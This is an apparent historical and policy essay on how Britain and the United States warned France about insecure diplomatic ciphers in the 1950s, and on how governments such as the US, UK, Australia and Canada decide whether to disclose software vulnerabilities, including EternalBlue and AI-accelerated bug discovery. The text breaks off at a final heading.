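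The report lists four principal risks, two of which the NSA has blacked out. The other two are political repercussions and French pressure for some kind of collaboration, presumably in codebreaking, which the delegates said they would firmly refuse. A joint approach would also reveal how closely Britain and the United States worked together in a field where governments guard their secrets most carefully. The delegates also worried that their own colleagues might see the French ciphers improve and wrongly assume that the other leaks had stopped.

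A heavily censored passage seems to discuss what would happen if other countries heard about the warning. The delegates were somewhat reassured because, in their experience, most of "the countries concerned" did not always respond effectively to such revelations. This probably means they feared other governments would strengthen their ciphers too.

### What Britain and America stood to lose

The deletions also hide what the two governments expected to give up by warning France, which was almost certainly their own ability to read French telegrams. No visible passage states this, but several are hard to explain otherwise. The conference report refers to cryptographic practices "observed in French diplomatic traffic", so somebody was studying that traffic. The AFSA study warns that, without assurances about French security, a blacked-out consequence would follow "without any compensating gains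 in security".

*Status of French Security Problem* (1951), a collection of American minutes and letters, traces the argument back to 1948. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, wanted to inform the French, despite objections from his expert advisers. A majority of the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), a committee of the departments and agencies concerned with signals intelligence, thought that too much would be lost. The National Security Council agreed, and Secretary of State George Marshall turned Bevin down.

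The board returned to the subject on 15 September 1950, after Admiral Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, raised some recent cases and said the information had probably reached Russia. Its members disagreed about how ignorant the French were. Admiral Stone, who directed AFSA, said the French had a secure system for high-level diplomatic messages but did not always use it when they should. A colonel who had consulted the technical experts reported that the French seemed to know what they were doing and might be using a poor system to protect a good one. Another admiral said that if the Americans ever told the French, it would be a good time to feed the Russians false information.

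In October the board's security committee still thought that the immediate benefits of warning France were worth less than something now redacted. By November the board had reversed this judgement, reasoning that American and French officials now worked together so closely that French leaks endangered American secrets. It accepted that it would probably lose whatever the redacted words describe. The London Signal Intelligence Board, USCIB's British counterpart, wrote in December that Britain would almost certainly lose something as well if the French were told. It was willing to accept this loss and proposed the conference.

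The Americans, however, did not want to discuss ciphers until France had a group of officials who could safely receive secret information. Stone (1951), in *LSIB Proposals Re French Security*, also suggested leaving the negotiations entirely to the British if possible. The British already had contacts among French cryptologists, and fewer American technicians would become known to the French under that arrangement.

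### Machines without an explanation

Six days before the conference opened, William F. Friedman of AFSA, who had led the army team that solved the Japanese Purple cipher, proposed a way to avoid the disclosure. In his memorandum of 25 April, AFSA's *U.S.-U.K. Conference on French communication insecurity* (1951), he suggested offering France enough Combined Cipher Machines (CCMs) for its embassies without telling it anything about the weakness of its ciphers. Britain and the United States had developed the CCM, a rotor machine, to use together, and France had already accepted it for some NATO messages.

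The Americans could say that the machines would make communications faster and easier, and that they had no objection to France using them for its own national messages. Friedman also wanted to help the French set up a workshop to wire their own rotors, and to share American experience in producing key lists. He estimated that France had about 100 diplomatic posts, so 200 machines would give each post two.

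He admitted that the Americans would lose the same thing by making the offer as by a disclosure, since any realistic improvement would have that effect. But the offer would avoid three of five serious disadvantages the State Department had identified, including damage to relations with friendly powers if the disclosure leaked. He pointed out that the Americans had not needed to mention the awkward subject, which is again blacked out, when they offered CCMs to NATO countries.

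The offer would have protected the source well. A government that lends the same machines to several allies might do so whether or not it can read their telegrams, so a French official could have inferred very little from the offer.

The conference considered an approach of this kind and gave five reasons against it. The most persuasive was that it would make too little impression. The French foreign ministry needed a drastic and expensive reorganisation of its cipher service, and the delegates doubted that the ministry would get the money without a major shock. Stone's remark about the secure system that the French neglected supports their argument, because a ministry that leaves one good system unused may do the same with another.

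Experience within NATO was more mixed. Supplying good equipment seems to have helped without ensuring that people used it. France had accepted two types of cipher machine for alliance messages without any shock. An internal comment in USCIB's *Allied (NATO) Communications Security* (1953), a later report on allied ciphers, attributes the relative condition of military communications to the supply of NATO systems. The adjective describing that condition is missing, but the writer evidently thought that the systems had helped. But the conference paper *Value to the USSR of COMINT Derived from the Communications of NATO* reports that some countries did not keep NATO messages to the approved channels.

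The shortage of machines was a practical objection to Friedman's figure of 200. The conference could find only about 20 immediately, and when another government asked for CCMs, AFSA's director could offer just ten. The delegates also feared that other NATO members would ask for the same help. But both objections concerned the number of machines, and they applied to some extent to the conference's own plan, which used the same model of machine.

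The remaining reasons were weaker. The delegates said the Soviet Union might steal the keys to the new machines, but that risk applied to any cipher they could have supplied. The lender could also have demanded precautions, as AFSA's director did when he required the other government to protect its machines. The delegates also thought France would not accept British and American experts just because it was offered equipment, though Friedman's rotor workshop might have brought some in less conspicuously.

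They also worried that a half-hearted approach would spoil a later one and make the British and Americans look insincere. This was a fair concern because a government that accepts machines to speed up its messages may resent learning the real reason afterwards. But Britain and the United States had known about the problem for at least three years, so even full disclosure would have raised the question of why they had waited.

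The delegates therefore chose mainly by guessing what would persuade French officials to act. They may have guessed correctly, but nobody had tried Friedman's approach on the foreign ministry.

### The plan to shock the ministry

The report does not show what the shock would have been, because the NSA has blacked out the central phrase. According to the surrounding text, the French contact would receive a statement and, "should he not believe this", his experts would see a demonstration. This most likely means that the ambassadors would say French diplomatic ciphers could be broken and, if necessary, have someone break one. It is unclear whether they would also have admitted to having read French telegrams.

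The delegates chose Alexandre Parodi, the secretary-general of the foreign ministry, as the single point of contact because he was a permanent official, while French ministers changed often. They also considered him reliable and able to carry out the reforms. The British and American ambassadors would see him together to apply as much pressure as possible, and nobody else in France was to be told unless both governments agreed. The delegates adopted Stone's idea of leaving the negotiations to the British only in part, if at all. A partly censored paragraph seems to reserve some task for one of the two governments, "but not both", and calls Britain the logical choice.

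Before the first meeting, the foreign ministry and the other departments that received its secret messages had to show that they intended to protect the information and were able to do so. Before any demonstration, Parodi would then have to promise three things:

- his ministry would reorganise its cipher service and replace its systems;
- it would accept British and American security standards without qualification;
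- it would let British and American representatives take part in the work.

If he believed the ambassadors without a demonstration, he would still have to make these promises. This sequence limited the disclosure, because a demonstration would reveal the most and might not be needed. Any examples shown to the French were to contain as little technical information as possible.

The technical plan combined American and British ideas. Friedman probably wrote AFSA's *U.S.-U.K. Conference on French insecurity* (1951), a comparison dated 26 April that bears the same office reference as his memorandum. It noted that the British had not mentioned French physical security. The British offered advice and experts, and wanted most important messages to use one-time systems, in which each piece of key is used only once. The Americans offered machines and thought one-time systems too cumbersome.

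The conference gave machines to the most important posts, such as Paris, London and Washington, and assigned a codebook with one-time pads to the next group. Lesser posts could keep selected French systems. The long-term loan would begin with 20 CCMs, eight from Britain and 12 from the United States, and 60 more would follow as NATO's needs allowed.

The machines would use a procedure called Simplex, in which every message had its own rotor arrangement, taken from a list made for one pair of posts. A clerk's mistake would then expose at most one message instead of a whole day's traffic on that channel. If a Soviet agent stole a list from an embassy, he could read only the messages on the links that embassy used. The delegates could not guarantee that French offices would keep their keys safe, so they chose a system that limited the damage from a theft.

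### From a French problem to a NATO problem

Both intelligence boards accepted the plan within a month, but President Truman did not approve it until 11 January 1952. The Americans then insisted on waiting for a British, French and American working group to report on security inside the French government, and for France to act on the findings. According to USCIB's history of the affair, the British suggested in mid-1952 that Secretary of State Dean Acheson might support immediate action. The Americans replied that their position had not changed.

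The British and Americans were quicker to approach another NATO member, whose name the NSA has deleted, about its misuse of NATO procedures. The Americans planned to cite the handling of a message from 6 July 1951 and to say they had learned of it from an agent. The British at first thought this too risky and unlikely to produce the wider improvement they wanted. They agreed on condition that the Americans raised only the abuse of NATO procedures and left the wider problem for later. The approach apparently went ahead, because the file mentions a response and a recommendation to close the matter until new abuses appeared. This complaint was easier to make than one about French national ciphers, since the other country had agreed to NATO's rules and could correct the violation without learning anything about codebreaking.

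In February 1953 USCIB appointed a committee to examine messages from NATO countries, mostly sent between 1 November 1952 and 1 May 1953. The committee reviewed 119 messages for possible breaches of NATO security rules. It found no sign of serious damage to American interests in that period, but said such damage had occurred before and might occur again.

The committee proposed teaching all the NATO countries better practices instead of confronting one of them directly. It wanted the lessons to be detailed enough to "permit reasonable suppositions" about a subject that is blacked out, presumably either the weakness of the allies' own ciphers or the Americans' ability to read them. The committee was willing to let the allies work this out but did not intend to tell them. It also recommended that the Americans and their partners keep studying allied messages to judge whether the lessons had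 worked.

One reader of the report objected that it avoided the main issue. He asked whether the Americans could accept cutting off a supply to "consumers", the intelligence agencies' term for people who read their reports. If the allies corrected their bad procedures and learned more about cryptography, he argued, they would also discover and abandon their weak systems. He wanted the report either to admit this loss or to recommend against the whole programme, and he preferred the first. His comment is the clearest sign that the Americans understood they would lose intelligence if the programme succeeded.

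USCIB accepted the committee's report on 28 May, with some changes. USCIB's *Allied (NATO) Communication Security* (1953) records that the board had certain pages sanitised before giving the report to the British, so even the closest partners did not see everything. The board also chose not to commit to particular steps on France before a second conference with the British, held in June.

NATO gave the two governments a respectable reason to raise the matter. The alliance had rules for protecting its own messages, but a member could send much the same information by national telegram in a weak cipher of its own. By December, according to USCIB's *Program to Improve the Communications Security of NATO Countries*, officials had prepared a note for the French, a brief for the approach and a draft memorandum for NATO. *Agreed Portion of Brief for Approach to the French on Communications Security*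 set out how the ambassadors should reply if the French brought up "the de Vosjoli approach on cipher machines", apparently an earlier French inquiry.

### The note that was meant to be obscure

On 24 March 1954 the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Harvey, and the American ambassador, Dillon, met Parodi, and Harvey read him a French summary of the note. USCIB's *Program to Improve Communications Security of NATO Countries* (1954) describes in detail what followed.

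Dillon reported that Parodi showed he had grasped the "true meaning" of the note, and that his first question was whether it was aimed mainly at France. The ambassadors told him it wasn't. This was misleading, because although the programme now covered the whole alliance, it had grown out of concern about France. Parodi agreed that the matter was serious and said he expected no difficulty in reaching agreement.

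On 2 April the French appointed Jean-Marc Boegner, head of the foreign ministry's NATO section, to continue the discussions. The Americans concluded that the ministry had taken their "deliberately obscure" note mainly at face value, as a NATO matter. Parodi seemed to have understood the hint, but he may not have explained it to his colleagues, or he may have preferred an interpretation less embarrassing to France.

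Four days later the French said they had no specific objections but wanted the foreign ministries' NATO sections to handle the matter. The British and Americans argued at length for using the three-power working group on security instead. The French gave in and Boegner withdrew. The working group arranged technical talks, which began in Paris on 22 April.

The specialists held ten meetings, ending on 1 May. Their official task was to draft a NATO memorandum on bad cipher practices, which they finished quickly. The French added an appendix on physical security. The specialists also discussed the B-211, a cipher machine made by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, at length, and somebody demonstrated the latest model. The Americans explained the principles of one of their newer machines, the AFSAM-7.

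The visitors sometimes had to conceal what they knew. The French repeatedly insisted that they would not tolerate certain practices, which the Americans described in their report as "nevertheless known to be current". The visitors had presumably seen the evidence in French messages, and could not contradict their hosts without revealing that.

Viala, the head of the foreign ministry's communications and cipher department, asked to meet an NSA delegate named Austin privately. Captain Muller, who ran the central technical service for ciphers, joined them. At the end, Viala made a short, slightly emotional speech of thanks. He said the French believed and understood everything the visitors had told them, "and also what you did not tell us". Muller said much the same and left the room. Viala then told Austin that he was new to his job but had already found much that was bad, and that he would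 now renew his efforts.

The Americans wrote down these words from memory, and they had an interest in reporting that their plan had worked. Still, it is hard to see what else Viala could have meant. He may have realised that the Americans were reading French telegrams, or only that they knew of specific faults in French ciphers. A general warning was enough either way, because as head of the department he could check his clerks' work against the list of bad practices. No one had admitted anything that either government would have had to deal with.

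### The memorandum and SECAN

The specialists addressed their memorandum to the NATO Council through the Standing Group, the committee of American, British and French officers that directed the alliance's military work. They said that one member's insecure national communications could endanger every member, and they asked each country to check its practices against a list. In the list, they ruled out using codes without further encipherment for secret diplomatic messages, and warned that a system that adds a key to the message is dependably safe only if the sender never reuses the key.

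The memorandum gave special attention to Hagelin's C and CX series of cipher machines. They combined each message with a stream of key numbers, so using the same starting position twice was dangerous. Suppose, in simplified form, that the machine adds the same key *k* to two messages, *p* and *q*, producing *p + k* and *q + k*. Subtracting one from the other cancels the key and leaves *p − q*. If an analyst guesses a likely word in the first message, he can use the difference to work out the corresponding letters of the second, and sensible text there suggests that the guess was right. Once he knows enough of both messages, he can recover the key and work back to the machine's internal settings.

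According to the memorandum, a single repetition by a careless operator could thus expose the machine's set-up, and an attack could be possible even without a repetition because the key was never truly random. With precautions, some of the machines were still adequate for limited traffic. The Americans had reason to know them well, because their army's M-209 was a Hagelin design. Stone's plan of February 1951 had proposed the M-209 for the second group of French posts, before the conference replaced it with a codebook and one-time pads.

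This advice could have come from a technical study of the machines, so it revealed little about its origin. Every NATO member was to receive the same list, and the British and Americans did not have to say which country had made which mistake.

Under the memorandum, countries that wanted to use Hagelin machines were to consult SECAN, the Standing Group Communications Security and Evaluation Agency in Washington. The memorandum urged each member to name a national agency that could write directly to SECAN about civil and military ciphers, and to ask SECAN for advice and technical help.

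The ambassadors had needed months of preparation for one conversation with Parodi, whereas a standing agency could answer questions routinely. It could examine a description of a country's cipher and then tell the country to replace it. The examination would be an ordinary explanation for the advice, so anything else the agency knew could stay hidden. USCIB's papers do not describe how SECAN worked in practice, but the arrangement had an obvious weakness, because a government that did not suspect its ciphers had no particular reason to ask. Members also had to trust an agency in Washington with details of their national systems.

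The Americans were already preparing for more requests. USCIB's *Procedures for Dealing with Requests from Foreign Nations for Cryptographic Assistance* (1954) records the creation of a joint committee on the subject in early June, a month after the Paris talks. Viala had asked for American aid during those talks, though only after some urging.

### Crypto AG and the danger of unexplained replacements

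Hagelin's company, Crypto AG, moved to Switzerland and later became the best-known example of a supplier that betrayed its customers. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970. Many of its government customers received machines with hidden weaknesses that let American and German codebreakers read their messages. The Post and ZDF also reported that Hagelin had earlier agreed, in an understanding negotiated by his friend Friedman, to sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved.

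An honest offer to replace a weak cipher can look the same as a dishonest one, because in both cases the supplier knows more than it says and asks the recipient to trust its equipment. If the offer is dishonest, the supplier can still read the recipient's messages afterwards, and the recipient may be unable to tell.

The visible evidence suggests the French plan was honest in this respect. Friedman expected his machines to end whatever the Americans were gaining from the old ciphers. He proposed that the French wire their own rotors, which would have made them less dependent on the lender, and the 1951 conference planned to teach them to produce one-time pads on a large scale. The memorandum's warning about Hagelin machines also gave its readers information they could check themselves. Nothing visible in the 1954 papers connects that warning with the arrangements over Crypto AG.

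But a government that received a similar offer of a machine today would have good reason to insist on making its own keys and having its own specialists examine the design. It could then accept a replacement without first learning what was wrong with the old system, although less skilled specialists might still miss a well-hidden weakness.

### Whether French ciphers improved

French cipher security may have begun to improve before the ambassadors met Parodi. A paper in USCIB's 1953 file reports a "marked improvement" during 1952 in the cipher security behaviour of a party whose name is blacked out. This is probably the French, since the paper concerns the approach to their foreign ministry. If so, the improvement began without the shock that the 1951 conference had considered essential. The NATO machines and pressure from the three-power working group may have helped, but the visible text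 does not give a cause.

The results of the 1954 talks are harder to establish. The American delegates had little doubt that the French would sincerely try to improve their security, but said it would take some time to learn whether it had improved. They thought the French specialists had the ability and official positions to succeed. Muller clearly meant to use the NATO memorandum to strengthen his authority over French ciphers.

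The obstacles were mostly organisational. France had no central body for communications security. Its specialists could issue good regulations but lacked the power to enforce them, and they did not know how people in the field were using their systems. The departments were cordial with one another but not candid. The British delegates also reported examples of poor physical security, which the Americans had not come across.

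By 20 May 1955 the two governments were preparing another approach. USCIB's *Allied (NATO) Communications Security (Approach to the French)* (1955) records that the Americans had agreed on a new note and were waiting for formal British approval. The French may have done too little, or the first round of talks may have made a second one easier. Either way, the British and Americans did not consider the matter finished.

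The best evidence would come from the continuing study of allied messages that the 1953 committee recommended. Analysts might have seen fewer errors in the traffic if the French had kept their old ciphers but stopped misusing them, and would have found the traffic unreadable if the French had adopted sound new ones.

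## How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

From 1948 to 1952, American officials argued over whether making French ciphers safer was worth the intelligence the United States would lose. US agencies face a similar choice whenever they find a zero-day in commercial software, and they decide through a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An agency has an "equity" in a flaw if it stands to gain or lose from the decision.

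The government set up the procedure in 2010, but few outsiders knew of it until April 2014. Bloomberg then alleged that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, and had not disclosed it. The Century Foundation recounts that Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, denied the claim and described a "rigorous and high-level decision-making process". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had to sue to get documents about the procedure.

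In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. The leak increased demand for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). On 15 November 2017 the White House published an unclassified charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), which contains the rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw.

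### Which flaws enter the American review

Under the charter, an agency must submit a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw counts as new if the government found it after 16 February 2010, when the original procedure took effect. It counts as publicly known if the maker is aware of it or someone has published it. Agencies don't have to submit badly configured devices or products designed without any security. They also don't have to submit flaws from open, unclassified research, or reports from outside researchers that they intend to pass on quickly.

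Agencies can also hold back flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, and flaws tied to sensitive operations. An agency that does so keeps its own record and reports directly to the chair of the review board. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has held back. The detailed rules are in a classified annex.

The exception for partners protects sources. An ally that shares a flaw may have learned of it from an agent or an intrusion, and would probably share less if officials from ten American departments could vote to reveal it. But an agency could use an agreement with a partner to avoid the review. In 2016 the FBI bought a way into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

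### From submission to decision

The NSA runs the secretariat. The agency that found the flaw sends it a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or restrict knowledge of it. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake in the decision have five business days to agree or object, and any that object must meet the submitting agency within seven business days to look for a compromise.

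If they cannot agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if the matter is urgent. Its members come from:

- the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury;
- the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget.

The NSA and the military's Cyber Command belong to the Defense delegation, and the FBI to that of Justice.

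The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency with a stake in the decision may contest the result, which sends the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the submitting agency normally tells the maker, within seven business days if possible. If it chooses restriction, it reconsiders the flaw every year until someone discloses or fixes it.

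News of a disputed flaw could therefore take about eight weeks to reach the product's maker, even without an appeal: 13 business days of consultation, up to a month waiting for the board, and seven business days for delivery.

Members have to consider four kinds of question:

- **Defence.** How widely do people use the product, how much harm could an attacker do, and how likely is an attacker to find the flaw? Would the maker fix it, and would enough users install the fix?
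- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** How valuable is the flaw, against which targets, and could the agency get the same result another way? Would disclosure reveal sources or methods?
- **Business.** How would companies react if they learned that the government had known?
- **Foreign relations.** How would other governments react?

The charter favours disclosure unless an agency can show an "overriding interest" in using the flaw. But it gives no weights for comparing, say, a risk to hospitals with access to a foreign ministry, so much depends on who takes part in the decision. In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, Aitel and Tait (2016) complained that an earlier version was meant to satisfy many interests but visibly satisfied none, and called it thin public relations cover.

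Outsiders can hardly test that judgement. The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary, yet Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* found that the government had not released any. The first figures came in February 2025, when the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. The board had considered ten of them in earlier years and presumably decided then to keep them, so the yearly reviews seem to change some decisions. The figures did not include how many flaws the government still held.

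### Between disclosure and silence

The board has several choices besides telling the maker everything and telling nobody. Each reduces some of the danger to users or to the source.

A government can send out protective advice without naming the flaw. For example, an agency could tell power companies to block a certain kind of network traffic. But people may ignore advice that comes without a reason, which is also the drawback of Friedman's plan for France. Very specific advice, such as an instruction to switch off one obscure feature, could also show attackers where to look for the flaw.

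The board can tell American and allied governments about the flaw in a classified notice. Those governments can then protect their own systems, though only by working around the flaw, since there is no fix. Companies and private citizens remain exposed, and each additional reader of the notice makes a leak more likely.

The government can also tell the maker about the flaw indirectly, so that the maker can fix it without necessarily learning that the government found it. The charter does not specify how to do this. This is almost as good for users as full disclosure, if the maker believes the report.

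Finally, the board can restrict agencies' use of the flaw, perhaps to a few important targets. Using an exploit less often gives opponents fewer chances to capture it and work out what it does, but they could still find the flaw by themselves.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

GCHQ (2018), the British signals intelligence agency, published its equities process a year after the American charter. Its experts may keep a flaw secret only if there is a clear and overriding national security benefit. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), gives the same test. Tech Monitor describes three bodies: a technical panel with members from across the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks; an Equity Board above it, which can include other departments; and an oversight committee.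 GCHQ also asked the commissioner to check the process from outside. It reviews its decisions within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

The British process differs from the American one mainly in who decides. SecurityWeek points out that it names only GCHQ and the NCSC, and that GCHQ has no public duty to report on it. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, criticised the lack of people from outside intelligence.

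Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued for keeping the defenders inside GCHQ. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he thought the other agencies would look for flaws anyway, and a separate NCSC would be less likely to hear of them. This is a good reason to keep the NCSC inside GCHQ, but it doesn't justify excluding the health or business ministries from disclosure decisions, since their systems are also at risk.

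SecurityWeek reports that the United States and Britain each exempt flaws received from the other from their disclosure reviews. So if the United States keeps a flaw secret but shares it with Britain, British officials don't consider disclosing it, even if British hospitals use the affected software. The exemption protects the American source, but it makes Britain's security partly dependent on an American decision.

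Australia and Canada also leave the decision to their signals intelligence agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate published principles in 2019 under which it normally discloses flaws but may keep one that offers valuable foreign intelligence. Canada's Communications Security Establishment has a review board that passes disagreements to more senior officials and finally to the agency's chief. Two outside bodies, one made up of parliamentarians, can examine the agency's work. Many other countries probably keep flaws without any such procedure, as RAND's *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017) noted.

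An agency that discloses a flaw may not explain how it learned of it. After GCHQ reported a powerful flaw to Microsoft, a Lawfare article suggested that GCHQ might have found the flaw and chosen to report it rather than use it, used it until an opponent captured the exploit, or caught somebody else using it. The article urged GCHQ to say which was true, to inform the debate about disclosure. But GCHQ had a reason to stay silent, because an opponent using the flaw could have learned from the answer whether GCHQ had noticed.

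### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House when it published the charter, gave the official argument in a White House post. He wrote that the government needs to keep a few tools to use against opponents so capable that their activities might otherwise go undetected.

Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the government kept very few zero-days each year, probably in single digits. He also discussed a flaw in Cisco's network equipment that the NSA had kept and the Shadow Brokers later exposed. At best, he suggested, the agency might have been watching intercepted communications for signs that someone else knew of the flaw, ready to warn Cisco if it saw any. He still thought that keeping this flaw and similar ones in Juniper and Fortinet products almost certainly violated the president's intent, if not the letter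 of his policy.

Such a plan makes keeping a flaw less reckless, but the agency has to notice in time that another attacker is using it. A careful intelligence service might use the flaw a few times against well-chosen targets and never appear in American intercepts.

Levy added that disclosure can sometimes make users less safe. When a maker publishes a fix, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. If most users never update, a fix may help attackers more than defenders. This argument is strongest for old equipment that owners rarely update, and fairly weak for phones and browsers that update themselves.

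Disclosing a flaw can also expose the source. A target that has kept records of its network traffic can search them for a newly disclosed exploit and discover that someone broke in years ago. It may then be able to link that intrusion to others by the same agency. The board therefore has to consider what disclosure would reveal about past operations as well as the access it would end.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

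A government that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. If others have a probability *p* of finding it in any one year, they miss it that year with probability 1 − *p* and miss it for *t* years in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵗ. The probability that someone finds it within *t* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure *p*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined about 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that a private group had let them study, and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. After one year, outsiders had found about 5.7 per cent of a typical stock of these flaws. A flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

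In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports in the records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption software OpenSSL. They found that at least two parties had independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws within a year.

The table uses RAND's rate, the upper end of Herr, Schneier and Morris's range and an assumed rate of 50 per cent.

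| Yearly chance of rediscovery | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 16% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 88% | 97% |

At RAND's rate, keeping a single flaw for three years looks like a reasonable risk, but keeping several flaws is riskier. If a government keeps ten flaws for one year, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the chance that someone else finds at least one is 44 per cent at RAND's rate and 89 per cent at the 20 per cent rate.

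The studies disagree partly because they looked at different flaws. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that specialists had turned into working exploits and kept private, which is closer to what an intelligence agency holds. But they had only one group's collection and could not count discoveries that other people kept secret, so the true rate was probably higher than 5.7 per cent. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws reported to makers. Many researchers look for these with similar tools, often for a reward, so they may find the same flaws as one another more often than an agency's specialists would.

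Neither study shows that the rate stays the same from year to year, as the formula assumes. In the Android records, 13.9 per cent of flaws had a second discoverer within 60 days and 20 per cent within 90, but only a little over 21 per cent within 120. Some flaws may be easy enough for several people to find at about the same time, while others stay hidden for years. If so, a flaw that nobody else has found in its first year is less likely to be rediscovered than the formula suggests. But rediscoveries may also have slowed because the maker had already fixed the remaining flaws.

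Rediscovery doesn't always lead to an attack, because many people who find a flaw report it. But an opponent who hasn't found the flaw can still learn of it by stealing the exploit.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It could take over a computer without its user doing anything. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of the Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former employees told them it produced extraordinary intelligence and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft.

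The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen the exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May an attacker released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later identified the attacker as North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

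The fix had been available for 59 days, so slow updating, which the NSA did not control, caused much of the damage. NotPetya, another destructive program that used EternalBlue among other methods, spread in late June, 105 days after the fix.

But the NSA's delay also mattered, because if it had told Microsoft in 2014, owners would have had about three years to update or replace their machines before anyone could release WannaCry. The agency disclosed the flaw only when it knew it had lost control of the exploit, which left users little time to act before attackers got it. A yearly review could easily have come too late. The case also shows that a flaw can be unsafe to keep even if others are unlikely to rediscover it, because the exploit can be stolen.

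Outside researchers also came to suspect that the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw, because Microsoft had credited nobody with reporting it and had released the fix a month before the stolen tools appeared.

In January 2020, the agency was more open about a different Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, which could let an attacker disguise malicious software as a trusted program. It told Microsoft about the flaw and allowed the company to credit it publicly. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that many people praised this as a shift from offence to defence, but expresses doubt. A single disclosure is little evidence of what other flaws the agency was withholding.

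### Daniel and Healey's call for change

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that AI will soon help find many more flaws, so the United States must change how it keeps them for offensive operations. Daniel had defended the process in 2014.

In an October interview, AFP's *Tech debt coming due* (2026), Daniel said that attackers have historically exploited only five or six per cent of known flaws, and that he saw no sign that the share was rising. But building a working attack now takes them hours or days instead of months.

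AI also makes it riskier for governments to keep a flaw secret in the hope that nobody else will find it. In April 2026, a security analyst named Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Another researcher agreed with the distributors of Linux, a widely used operating system, to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared fixes, but other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it within hours.

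These are anecdotes, and a flaw in an online shop may be much easier to find than one an intelligence agency would want. But there is good reason to expect the same pattern in harder cases, because when many people use the same model to search the same program, their discoveries are no longer independent. The risk can then jump on the day a capable model becomes available. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording of a May 2026 meeting at which Microsoft engineers made this point. One asked whether releasing Anthropic's Mythos model on 1 June would mean that adversaries had Microsoft's flaws on 2 June, and colleagues said yes.

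OpenAI's models helped find two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and the finders reported them privately in August. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* reports that the maintainers spent two months preparing a fix, and that Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before the public announcement. Someone may have found the flaws independently, or word of them may have leaked from the people working on the fix.

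The 50 per cent rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured a yearly rediscovery rate for the strongest current models. But it shows that yearly reviews could be far too infrequent. At RAND's old rate, a kept flaw had a 5.7 per cent chance of rediscovery between yearly reviews. To hold the risk at that level, the board would have to review each flaw about every 96 days at a yearly rate of 20 per cent, and about every 31 days at 50 per cent. A disputed case can also take eight weeks, longer than the six weeks in which eleven people reported Anand's flaw.

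According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, critics had already proposed keeping flaws secret for less time, reviewing them more often, and giving private companies seats on the board. Faster discovery makes the first two proposals more urgent, but they would add work for a board that meets monthly, at a time when agencies may be submitting many more flaws. The board might have to disclose most flaws automatically and discuss only the few that an agency badly wants to keep secret.

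AI could also weaken or strengthen the case for keeping flaws secret. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes how faster discovery could leave government hackers with fewer flaws to exploit. If replacements remain easy to find, an agency loses little by disclosing any one flaw. But if makers use AI to remove most of the flaws in their products, the remaining ones will be more valuable, and agencies will argue harder for keeping them. AI also strengthens Levy's objection to disclosure by making exploits faster to build. Anand used a language model to turn fixes for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

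### Gold Eagle

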